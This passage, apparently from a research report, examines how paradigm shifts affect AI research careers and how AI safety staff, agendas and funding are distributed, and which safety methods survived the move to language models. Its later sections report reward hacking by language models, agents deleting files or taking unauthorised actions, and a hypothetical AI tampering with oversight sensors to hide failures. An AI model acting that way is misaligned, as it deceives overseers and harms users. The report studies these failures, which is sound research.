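Both insiders and outsiders brought about the change. Sutskever moved from image recognition to translation, and Bengio's group in Montreal developed attention for the same task, so some of the main ideas came from the minority that CIFAR had supported. But Devlin had worked on statistical systems before he led the team behind BERT, an influential pretrained language model. Philipp Koehn, a leading figure in phrase-based translation, co-wrote a widely read study of the weaknesses of neural translation in 2017. No one seems to have counted how many of their colleagues switched to neural methods and how many left the field.

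Some kinds of work survived the change much better than others. Researchers spent years adding grammar and meaning to statistical translation systems, often with good results on small datasets. Google tested such ideas at full scale, but its statistical system remained a table of phrases until it was replaced, and Saphra and colleagues conclude that the work produced no lasting inventions. Collections of translated texts, however, remained just as useful for neural systems.

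Experience with evaluation also kept its value. Translation researchers had learned that people who compare outputs two at a time often rank them inconsistently, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Evaluators also tend to reward fluent text even when it is inaccurate. Developers who train language models on human preferences now face both problems.

Saphra and colleagues, writing to reassure researchers alarmed by ChatGPT, note that many lasting careers began in areas that are now forgotten. This is good evidence that researchers can survive a change of paradigm, but it doesn't cover the dissertations abandoned in 2005 or the people who left the field after 2014.

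### The turn to pretrained language models

BERT, which Google released in 2018, made pretraining the normal way to work on language. Researchers could download the model and adapt it to a task with a fairly small set of labelled examples. Gururaja and colleagues found that 46.7% of the 2021 papers in the main archive of language research cited it. Only two other papers had ever passed 20% in a single year. A paper may cite BERT without using it, so the figure is a better measure of attention than of adoption. Still, few fields have probably turned to one method so quickly.

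The study's 26 researchers were interviewed between November 2022 and May 2023, just as ChatGPT appeared. They described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to apply the new method to every available task, which one interviewee called "land grab stuff". When the easy results run out, more people study the method's faults or look for a different one, until the next breakthrough.

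Most interviewees had a low opinion of the rush, but they said people join it because the projects are quick and likely to succeed, and because the first paper to apply a method to a task collects many citations. Some had done such work early in their careers in case their riskier projects failed. One joked that you could find theirs by sorting their publications by number of citations. So once a new paradigm has been shown to work, career incentives can draw researchers to it as strongly as they once kept them in the old one.

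Switching had also become easier. Researchers used to write most of their software themselves, and one interviewee recalled spending about 90% of the time re-implementing other people's papers. Shared libraries and pretrained models later supplied much of the expertise that newcomers lacked, so a new student could start producing results in a few weeks instead of six months.

The same tools make it harder to leave the common path, because anyone who does has to build replacements. The programming language Python is a small example. Several mid-career interviewees disliked it intensely, and one hoped that the field's next paradigm shift would be away from it. Even its fiercest critics used it for most of their research, because no other language had such good tools. One interviewee also complained that papers that break with the paradigm get bad peer reviews, which is "fatal these days". More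 interviewees blamed poor reviewing on the field's rapid growth, which had left much of the work to junior researchers.

Growth also makes it harder to tell who switched to the new methods. The archive had 715 different authors in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022, and the number of first-time authors had been rising exponentially since the mid-2010s. Many BERT users had never worked any other way. One interviewee described colleagues from linguistics departments who left because the focus on machine learning alienated them. The study could not include such people, because it selected researchers with at least three publications in the area. Its interviewees had all succeeded in the field and stayed, so it probably understates how much the change hurt researchers.

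### Fast conversion after a long wait

The table compares how long each approach took to produce a convincing result with how soon the field responded. The early attempts are examples from the histories above, and other starting dates are possible.

| Approach | Early attempt | Convincing result | Gap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks with trainable hidden units | 1962 | 1986 | 24 years | Six times as many researchers by 1988 |
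| Neural networks for images | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | Used by most ImageNet entrants in 2013 |
| Neural machine translation | 1997 | 2014 | 17 years | Google's switch in 2016 |
| Neural language models | 2003 | 2018 | 15 years | BERT cited by nearly half of papers in 2021 |

The quick responses are evidence against strong career lock-in. Translation researchers gave up their main method in about two years, whereas surgeons kept performing radical mastectomies for years after the evidence had gone against the operation. In the hiring model's terms, the translation contests gave the field high power. Newcomers account for part of the speed, but companies and established researchers also switched.

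Switching paradigms quickly does not prove good judgement, though. The researchers who rushed into neural networks in 1987 had much weaker evidence than those who switched after AlexNet, and many of the earlier group later left for other work.

The long gaps in the table are harder to interpret because either of two causes could produce them. Careers may have kept too many researchers from working on the new approach for it to succeed, or the approach may not have been ready and would have failed however many people tried it. Backpropagation went almost unused for twelve years, which suggests a shortage of people. Neural networks for images and translation seem mostly not to have been ready, because suitable chips and large datasets were lacking before the late 2000s.

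Like the examples of exaptation, these histories include only ideas that survived, so they leave out the cases in which lock-in would have done the most harm.

AI safety researchers may face the same long wait for a paradigm change, but without the fast conversion at the end. Contest scores made the leads of AlexNet and neural translation obvious. No contest with comparable authority ranks methods for keeping AI systems safe, so supporters of a better method might have no single result that would persuade their colleagues.

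## Where AI safety careers and funding are concentrated

AI safety has no contest that ranks its methods, so mentors, employers and funders largely decide which ones get tried. Most of the field works on today's trained models, mainly language models. About a fifth of recent safety research would make no sense without a language model. Almost another three fifths studies or tests current models with methods that might still be useful after those models are replaced.

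### Who employs safety researchers

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 67 active organisations with the equivalent of 604 full-time technical staff, compared with about 300 such staff in 2022. The author estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then put the whole organisation in one category. The table adds up the staff in each category.

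| Category | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly empirical | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Language-model safety, including chain-of-thought monitoring | 86 | 14% |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 11 | 2% |
| Systems of several AIs | 11 | 2% |
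| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 26 | 4% |

Assigning each organisation to a single category distorts the picture. All 40 Anthropic staff in the count are classed as interpretability researchers, although the company also works on many other safety problems. Several readers thought the figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were too low. The research firm Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people, "in some sense", work on improving models' behaviour through further training, mostly at the large companies. Including them would put agent foundations below 1% of the total.

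### How much of the research needs a language model

Arb Research also sorts the field by subject in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which groups papers and posts from the year to November 2025 into agendas, or clusters of projects with similar methods or aims. Excluding separate lists for individual companies, the review gives counts for 74 agendas. These total 772 papers and posts, including some counted under more than one agenda.

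The share of safety research that presupposes language models depends on how strictly we define "presupposes". On a strict definition, an agenda presupposes them only if its subject would disappear without a system that works in text. Chain-of-thought monitoring qualifies, as does research on how prompts or an adopted persona change a model's behaviour. Fifteen agendas meet this test, accounting for 167 of the 772 papers and posts, or 22%. The largest is sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler pieces that people can interpret. The review describes it as a way to study language models, but researchers can apply it to other networks. Excluding it lowers the share to 16%.

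Loosely defined, an agenda is tied to the current paradigm if its researchers mainly experiment on today's trained models. The first four groups in the table fit this definition, and they produced 612 papers and posts, or 79% of the total.

| Group of agendas | Papers and posts | Share | Number that meet the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping and monitoring models' behaviour | 202 | 26% | 116 |
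| Interpretability | 202 | 26% | 44 |
| Evaluations, including attacks on models | 183 | 24% | 5 |
| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% | 2 |
| Theory | 65 | 8% | 0 |
| Systems of several AIs, and AI in society | 62 | 8% | 0 |
| Learning from rewards and uncertain preferences | 20 | 3% | 0 |
| Safety by construction | 13 | 2% | 0 |

The boundaries between the groups are rough, since some people in the lower groups experiment on language models and some interpretability researchers study image models. The data also has errors. A member of AE Studio, one of the companies in the review, reported that the three papers listed for its agenda had real links but made-up titles.

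A more serious problem is that the review can count only published work. Arb Research says the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that someone can already write a paper about. Experiments on an existing model can produce several papers in the time a theorist takes to find out that an idea fails. The counts therefore probably exaggerate how much of the field's effort goes into current models.

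One small agenda starts from the worry that safety research has overfitted to the current paradigm. Its followers argue that if later AI runs on something other than today's chips and linear algebra, methods that read or adjust a network's internal activity will not transfer. They want a way to infer a system's goals whatever it runs on. Seven of the 772 papers and posts in the review come from this agenda.

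### What funders ask for

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) planned to spend about $40 million over five months on the 21 research areas in its *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). Fourteen of the areas concern language models, judging by their descriptions or the headings they appear under. Five concern trained neural networks in general. The other two are conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new ways to align superintelligent systems.

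Open Philanthropy starred eight research areas as favourites, six on language models and two on trained networks. It warned applicants that it would set a high bar for three others: the two that do not depend on current systems, and one that would replace today's language models with more transparent designs.

Open Philanthropy may have thought these subjects important despite setting a high bar for them. In the same document, it doubts that any existing technique will keep working on systems far more capable than people, and calls for "fundamental research toward a more principled theory" of AI behaviour. It may have been cautious because weak proposals on such subjects are hard to recognise. But it also admitted that its list was biased "toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Familiarity helps evaluators spot bad proposals, and it also favours applicants whose work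 resembles what the evaluators once did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tried to correct for this with its international fund, the Alignment Project. When the fund opened, AISI said it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents the subjects as questions for different academic disciplines, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, so that a mathematician or economist can apply without first becoming a machine-learning researcher.

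More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. It judged applications partly on feasibility and how readily someone could act on the results, so tractable projects may still have had an advantage. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund was similar in size to Open Philanthropy's call, and about a fifth of the fund came from a company that builds language models.

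Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offers grants in two tiers, one of up to $1 million and one of $1 million to more than $5 million. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes the subject as understanding, predicting and controlling risks from "frontier AI systems". A theorist could apply, but would have to connect the theory to the most advanced current systems.

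The balance may be changing as budgets grow. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* announced $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, to scale up "rigorous alignment research". This is the funder's largest AI safety grant and four times the planned size of its 2025 call. Irving helped invent debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. Researchers have studied this method with both proofs and experiments. Coefficient Giving has also invited founders to build institutions around safety problems that "no one owns". Grants this large could let a few people change how work is distributed across the field within a year or two.

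### From a fellowship to a laboratory job

Computer science graduates who want to work on AI safety usually enter the field through a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced mentors. The mentors come from existing organisations, so the projects on offer resemble the work those organisations already do. More mentors can supervise research on current models, which gives graduates their first incentive to study them before they have done any research.

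The fellowship project lasts a few months. A graduate who studies a language model can download one, run an experiment in the first week and see whether the idea works. A graduate who chooses a theoretical problem may spend the whole fellowship learning why earlier attempts failed. By the end, the first graduate probably has a paper, which is much easier to show to a stranger than the second graduate's better understanding of the problem.

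Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, an unofficial compilation, reports that 78% of MATS alumni work in alignment and that more than 40% of Anthropic's fellows get full-time jobs. If these figures are right, fellowships are a main source of new staff. Calling the system biased would require evidence that fellows who chose theory did worse than the others, which neither figure provides. A laboratory also has a legitimate reason to prefer fellows who did experiments, because it needs people to test its next model, which will probably resemble the last one.

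MATS's *Coefficient Giving* describes a stream in which fellows assess proposals sent to that funder and may draft part of a future call for research. One of their mentors, Jake Mendel, was a research scientist at Apollo Research, which evaluates models, before he became a grantmaker. Moves like this bring technical knowledge into grantmaking, but they also mean that people who entered the field by working on current models help choose the topics of future calls for research.

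### Applying the hiring model

In Akerlof and Michaillat's hiring model, a worse paradigm can survive if evaluators favour candidates who work as they do and can hardly tell good work from bad. Suppose, purely for illustration, that agent foundations is the better paradigm and everyone else in the staff table follows the worse one. Its followers then make up about 1.3% of evaluators, so σ = 0.013. They gain ground only if

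(α + β)[1 + ε(1 − 2σ)] < 1.

With the earlier values of α = 0.3 and ε = 0.3, β has to be below about 0.47, which means the field's power has to be above about 0.53. The earlier example assumed a power of only 0.40, so agent foundations would dwindle however good it was.

If the bias ε is 0.1 instead of 0.3, a power of 0.39 is enough for agent foundations to grow slowly. So the outcome depends on how strongly safety mentors and employers favour their own kind of work, which nobody has measured. The concentration of staff makes the trap possible but doesn't show that the field is in it.

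The trap is also less likely in safety research than in the model. It requires that almost nobody change paradigm, but safety researchers change subject fairly often. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had seen many people move into safety from other research and do useful work. The number of technical safety staff grows by about 21% a year, so it doubles in under four years. If newcomers choose their subjects freely, they can change the field before most of the current staff retire.

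If fellowships choose for them, however, growth has the opposite effect. Each new class of fellows learns what the mentors do, and the most successful become mentors themselves. Fast growth would then entrench the present distribution sooner than in an old academic discipline.

### Whether safety researchers can tell good agendas from bad

No one has measured the power of safety research in the model's sense, so these estimates are inferences. Power is probably moderate or high for work on failures that people can already produce, and probably low for work meant to keep much more capable systems safe.

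Many claims about current models are easy to check. If a researcher says a defence stops jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training), others can try to break it. If a method is said to erase a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, others can try to recover it. In a control experiment, one team plants sabotage and another tries to catch it. A poor method can fail such tests within days, even if its inventor is well regarded.

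Tests of a model's motives are less decisive. Arb Research notes a common criticism that evaluations of deception use "artificial and contrived" scenarios, in which the model may be playing along with a dramatic story. Competent researchers can disagree about whether the same transcript shows scheming. Better experiments might narrow the disagreement, since the systems already exist.

There are no superintelligent systems to test yet. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, called it "extremely challenging to reason well" about which approaches are most promising for reducing the risks from such systems. That comes close to admitting that it has little ability to tell good approaches from bad ones. Expert opinion is a poor substitute for testing, because experienced researchers often disagree about whether entire agendas have any value.

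If this inference is right, bias matters most where the evidence is weakest. Researchers can demonstrate a better jailbreak defence to a hostile audience, but to win support for a better theory of how to align superintelligence, they have to persuade people who are mostly trained in something else and who would be right to reject most such theories.

The combination also affects which subjects researchers choose. A young researcher may prefer work that evaluators can judge reliably, because the result of the evaluation then depends less on luck. Experimental work on current models would then attract more people even if nobody thought theory was less important.

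### The dispute over tractable problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field has already failed in this way. *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares safety researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth illustrates this with two invented graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays and his funders keep paying him.

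The field fills up with people like Bob even though nobody in this story makes an obvious mistake. Alice leaves because she judged the problem accurately, and the funders reward the only progress they can see. Wentworth concedes that, under this model, the easy problems could be the right ones. He believes they are not, but leaves that argument to other essays.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A newcomer might notice that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, which would hide the failure and remove the feedback that researchers normally learn from. The newcomer doesn't know where to start, so they return to an easier problem and find a reason to call it useful. Wentworth also suspects that companies adopt whichever theory of AI risk lets them keep building. He would recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics PhD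 and have them form a community mostly separate from the current field.

The separate community is the most interesting part of the proposal because, in the hiring model, a small camp with better ideas can survive if it judges its own candidates. Wentworth praises ILIAD, a theory conference, as a place where this has begun to happen, though one reviewer of the essay reported that people at ILIAD were divided about it.

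That reviewer called much of what Wentworth condemns "correct prioritization by tractability" and said he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. The reviewer also cited interpretability researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor but a few people do good work. By that standard, a field full of easy projects may still be healthy if the few hard ones continue. Another reviewer found the account of researchers flinching from hard problems insightful, but thought that people who follow their curiosity without trying to solve the whole problem can also produce good alignment research.

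Arb Research's data gives Wentworth some support. The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) matches agendas to researcher David Dalrymple's list of hard problems. Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, and only six address corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. But many projects can fit under "values", and the matches are the reviewers' best guesses. The data would also look much the same whether the field was avoiding hard problems or sensibly postponing them.

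#### Whether small improvements accumulate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied to Wentworth that many fields have no single hard problem at their centre. People make AI systems more capable by improving the training data, the architecture, the optimiser and the hardware, mostly independently, and the gains multiply. If four groups each cut the cost of training by 20%, together they reduce it to 0.8⁴, or about 41% of the original, without any of them solving a central problem. Greenblatt thinks medicine and mechanical engineering often work the same way. Paradigm changes have occurred in these fields, but rarely.

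Wentworth answered that deep learning progresses in small steps because somebody has already solved its central problem, and that before then researchers took most small steps within approaches that the field later abandoned. The history of machine translation partly supports him, since the translated texts and the experience with evaluation stayed useful but the work on grammar did not.

Greenblatt replied that people often fail to notice when the central problem has been solved. Many researchers doubted deep learning long after it had begun to work. If a field can't tell whether its present approach is sufficient, it may be reasonable for many people to bet on it. This supports having a large share of safety researchers work on current models, though the same uncertainty is also a reason to have some work on other things.

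#### Whether AI will do the research first

The two men disagree most about timing. Both expect the paradigm to change before AI reaches the limits of what is physically possible. Greenblatt doubts that it will change before AI systems can replace people in every kind of intellectual work, including safety research. If it doesn't, today's researchers only need to make those first systems trustworthy, and the systems can handle whatever comes next. He guessed that careful use of current methods might bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to about 25%, and said he could imagine being persuaded of a much lower figure.

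In the earlier formula for a technique's expected value, Greenblatt thinks that p, the chance of a change coming too soon, is small. Wentworth answers that even if p is zero, people will have to judge whether the AI systems' safety research is any good. To notice work that looks convincing but fails under the next paradigm, human supervisors need to understand what carries over between paradigms. He thinks that this is already most of the hard problem, so handing the problem to AI does not avoid it. Greenblatt believes that people could instead test the systems' judgement on other questions, much as one might trust a doctor's advice without being able to check the medicine.

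Greenblatt's position seems stronger for the first systems that take over research, if they resemble the ones people have studied. That is less certain than when he wrote, because OpenAI reportedly changed the architecture of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, while people were still responsible for safety research. A change in one layer of the paradigm does not overturn all the others, but it could come just when people most need their existing methods to work. Wentworth's position is stronger on how the handover could go wrong than on what to do about it, because he names few results from work on the hard problems that a supervisor could use today.

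### The case for agent foundations

Agent foundations is the clearest alternative to studying current models. Its researchers study what must be true of any system that pursues goals. One problem is how an AI system that rewrites itself or builds a successor can predict whether the new version will keep the same goals, even though the new version may be able to reason in ways the old one can't. An answer would apply to transformers and to architectures that don't exist yet. Researchers in this area also look for proofs that certain kinds of safe system are impossible, which could save others from trying to build them.

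If such a theory succeeded, it would keep almost all its value after a change of paradigm. With an even chance of a change, the specialised technique in the earlier example has an expected value of 5.5, so a theory that loses nothing would be the better choice if it were worth more than 5.5 today. But nobody can show what the theory is worth. The strongest objection to agent foundations has always been that its present value may be close to zero, in which case it would be worth little even if it kept all of that value.

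Agent foundations used to have a larger place in AI safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, developed and promoted it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI's technical work, with ten staff, as closed in 2024, and lists MIRI again as an advocacy organisation with five staff. The three groups that remain in the agent foundations category have eight staff in total, so on these figures the closure removed more than half of the people in it.

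The closure also damaged the reputation of agent foundations. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. MIRI's failure is some evidence that the problems are hard, but it doesn't show that similar approaches are doomed, because it was a single organisation trying particular methods with a small staff. The commenter thought the broad goals of agent foundations remain essential to any serious attempt at alignment.

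The success of deep learning had already weakened the case for theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude tricks and intuition, and that alignment would probably come the same way. The essay was sceptical even of Paul Christiano's attempts to explain neural networks mathematically, though his work is much closer to real systems than agent foundations is. This is a reasonable inference from the record, but trial and error depends on seeing the errors, and it may stop working when it matters most if a capable system can hide its failures, as in Wentworth's example of the sensors.

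Funders who share that worry still have a practical reason to favor experiments, since they can learn something from most of them, while a grant for theory may produce nothing visible for a decade. The Alignment Project's interest in theoretical subjects suggests that some money is available for theory, though much of it may go to complexity theory or economics, where applicants already have academic posts and established standards of proof. Researchers in agent foundations often have neither, and would struggle to find another employer if one of the three remaining groups closed.

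## Which safety work survived the move from game-playing agents to language models

Between about 2018 and 2022, the leading edge of AI research moved from game-playing agents to models pretrained on text. Safety researchers had already built an agenda around the game-playing agents, so the change is a rough test of how much safety work outlasts the systems it was designed for. Methods that needed only a person's judgement of a system's outputs carried over well, but most of those that needed a complete description of the agent's surroundings did not. The problems that this second group addressed came back once language models began to use computers.

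### Safety research in the years of AlphaGo

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan recalled watching DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The win made her worry about how to steer such systems in the real world. Most of what people want is harder to define than winning at Go.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned similar worries into five research problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect), or close its eyes so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because nobody has time to check each decision (a failure of scalable oversight). It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens (unsafe exploration), or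 use its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift). Amodei and colleagues wanted problems "ready for experimentation today" and wrote mostly about reinforcement learning and supervised learning, though they expected similar problems in other kinds of AI.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) presents eight safety problems as small games on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells. Each game is a Markov decision process, defined by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward R. Each also has a second score, R*, which measures what the designer wanted and which the agent never sees. Two of the best learning agents of the time became good at raising R but did badly on R* wherever the two scores differed. The researchers had expected this, because the agents' training gave them no information about R*.

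The grids also limited what the suite could cover. Leike and colleagues left out interpretability and scalable oversight, which they considered important but hard to express as grids. The omission did little harm, because interpretability still grew into one of the field's largest areas, but a field that relied only on this suite would have neglected interpretability.

### Why RLHF carried over

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a reward. A person watched two video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trained the agent to earn a high predicted reward, while the person kept comparing new clips.

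If r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

With predicted rewards of 3 and 2, P is about 73%. If the person chooses the first clip, training adjusts the reward model to raise P slightly. If the person chooses the second, training lowers P by a larger amount, because that choice had a lower predicted probability.

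The method worked on simulated robots and Atari video games. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, spending between 30 minutes and five hours per task. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person roughly an hour.

The formula works unchanged if we replace the clips with two answers to the same question, because nothing in it refers to a game, a robot or a state of the world. OpenAI researchers were applying the method to language models by 2019, and in 2022 they used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, which led to ChatGPT. They still had people compare outputs, but they changed other parts, such as the learning algorithm, and started from a pretrained model instead of an untrained agent.

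Learning a reward function from human preferences was already portable before 2017. Christiano and colleagues credit the same basic approach to earlier researchers, who applied it to much smaller problems, sometimes with hand-coded task features. The 2017 paper added a way to use it with deep neural networks.

RLHF became standard but is still unreliable. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* that a model trained this way often learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It can score highly with incoherent or flattering answers. Later methods without a separate reward model have produced similar behaviour.

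### Why side-effect penalties did not

Penalties for side effects were meant to prevent an AI system from doing great harm by taking drastic steps towards its objective, such as seizing control of the power supply. If designers could discourage every large effect that the task didn't require, they might prevent such harm without first specifying everything people value. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed this ambitious aim on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021).

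Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the agent a total reward of

r − β·d(s, s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent acts, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s departs from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Choosing the baseline was difficult. If the baseline s′ is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent any change at all. In one test, it took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If s′ is the state that would have followed had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then put it back because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems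 by comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

They then defined d as the average loss of access to other states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

N is the number of possible states, the sum runs over every state x, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x.

In one of the gridworlds, a box blocks the agent's way, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the visible rewards as 45 for that route and 43 for a detour that pushes the box sideways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 10 and that the corner route puts six of ten states out of reach, while the detour puts only one out of reach. The penalties are then 6 and 1, which makes the totals 39 and 42, so the detour scores higher.

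A designer can't list every possible state for an agent that manages someone's email. A single one-kilobyte file has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, and the full state would include what the recipients know and remember. To calculate the penalty for sending a message, the designer would have to predict what would happen if the agent didn't send it. Doing nothing isn't a neutral baseline either, because the message might be a warning about a gas leak. Amodei and colleagues warned of part of this difficulty in 2016, noting that whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing could depend on how the designer describes the state.

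By 2020 researchers had a related penalty working in a simulated world much larger than the tiny grids used earlier. But Krakovna later agreed that such penalties were not very useful for alignment, except for clearing up confusion, and moved on to other subjects. Pretraining had also weakened the case for them, because they were meant for agents that knew nothing about human preferences, and a language model can usually predict that people do not want their vases broken.

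#### The problem came back without the method

An agent can know what people want and still not act on it. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests language-model coding agents for nearly the same failure, "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless task but deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls in the process.

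*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents took actions that the user had not authorised, such as writing to the wrong record, in 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. This happened in 15.2% of 2,211 runs with 11 models, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%. The test compares the record of the agent's actions with what the user had permitted, which is much easier to define than the distance between two states of the world.

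Current safeguards address the same concern with reversibility as in 2018, but they use a person's label or a simple rule in place of the planned calculation over all possible states. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes systems that give each action only the permissions it needs, block actions that are hard to reverse, or try out risky actions on simulated tools. A widely used protocol for connecting models to software lets developers label a tool "destructive", though the label is only advisory.

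### Cooperative games, debate and circuits

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the robot has to learn this from the human's behaviour. The game assumes a list of world states, a list of actions for each player and a known set of possible goals. Solving it exactly took a lot of computation, because the solver had to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each possible goal. With five actions and ten possible goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth in computation and solved larger problems, but these were still far smaller than a conversation.

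The idea of learning goals from people survived better than the mathematics of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the problem as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. Christiano and colleagues noted that RLHF could be seen as a special case of this game in which the human can act only by stating preferences. But RLHF leaves out the robot's uncertainty about the human's goals. That uncertainty was one of the theory's main attractions because it gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off.

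Debate needed less from the system. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI agents take turns making short statements and a human decide which was more truthful and useful. They argued mathematically that a judge with limited time can settle questions in the complexity class NP by examining a single answer, and questions in PSPACE, which includes NP and probably much more, by hearing two perfect debaters. In a modest experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debating agents chose the pixels.

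Language models suited debate better than the systems of 2018 because they could make statements in ordinary language, but the theory still needed repair. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the original version could require an honest debater to do an exponential amount of computation, and designed versions that require only a manageable amount. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out four conditions for using debate to argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its company's work: the agent must have become good at debate, success at debate must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. Each condition depends on unfinished research. Theoretical work continues in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), while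 *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) questions the human judge, the part of the method that has changed least.

The study of circuits, the connected parts of a network that together perform a recognisable function, began with image models. By 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues had found units that respond to curves and traced how a network combined windows and wheels into a detector for cars. They assumed that researchers could inspect the network's weights and that its parts would have meanings people could recognise. Developers of language models can still inspect the weights, but researchers had to work out new mathematics for attention, a mechanism those image models lacked. Recognisable parts have remained hard to find. According to the company blog Apolo, OpenAI researchers reported in November 2025 that they had trained small transformers with only about one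 in a thousand weights nonzero, which made the circuits about 16 times smaller. The researchers changed the model to suit the method, and nobody yet knows whether this would work at the size of a leading system.

### The return of reward hacking

Amodei and colleagues predicted in 2016 that reward hacking was "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". Game-playing agents already exploited bugs to win. Pretraining on text offers less opportunity for reward hacking, because the main way for a model to reduce its loss is to predict the text better. RLHF brought the problem back, with models producing answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. In reasoning models, the problem again looks much as it did in games, because developers train these models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and a model can sometimes pass the check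 without doing the task.

Çağatan and Zhao reused the gridworlds, presenting them as text to four language models without stating the goal. In a race that rewards the agent for stepping on arrows around a track, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off the same arrow instead of completing laps. In the grid with an absent supervisor, it earned an average visible reward of 28.09 but a hidden score of only 13.39. When they trained smaller models on the games with reinforcement learning, the gap between visible reward and hidden score widened.

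Some of these results are ambiguous. The absent-supervisor game is meant to reveal agents that behave worse when nobody is watching, but the models took the forbidden shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. One model got a high safety score in the off-switch game because it mistook the switch-off tile for something to collect. It is also unclear whether a model that was never told the goal is gaming it. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, though another model reached 48 without being told. The old tests are useful again, but researchers need to check the scores against what the models did.

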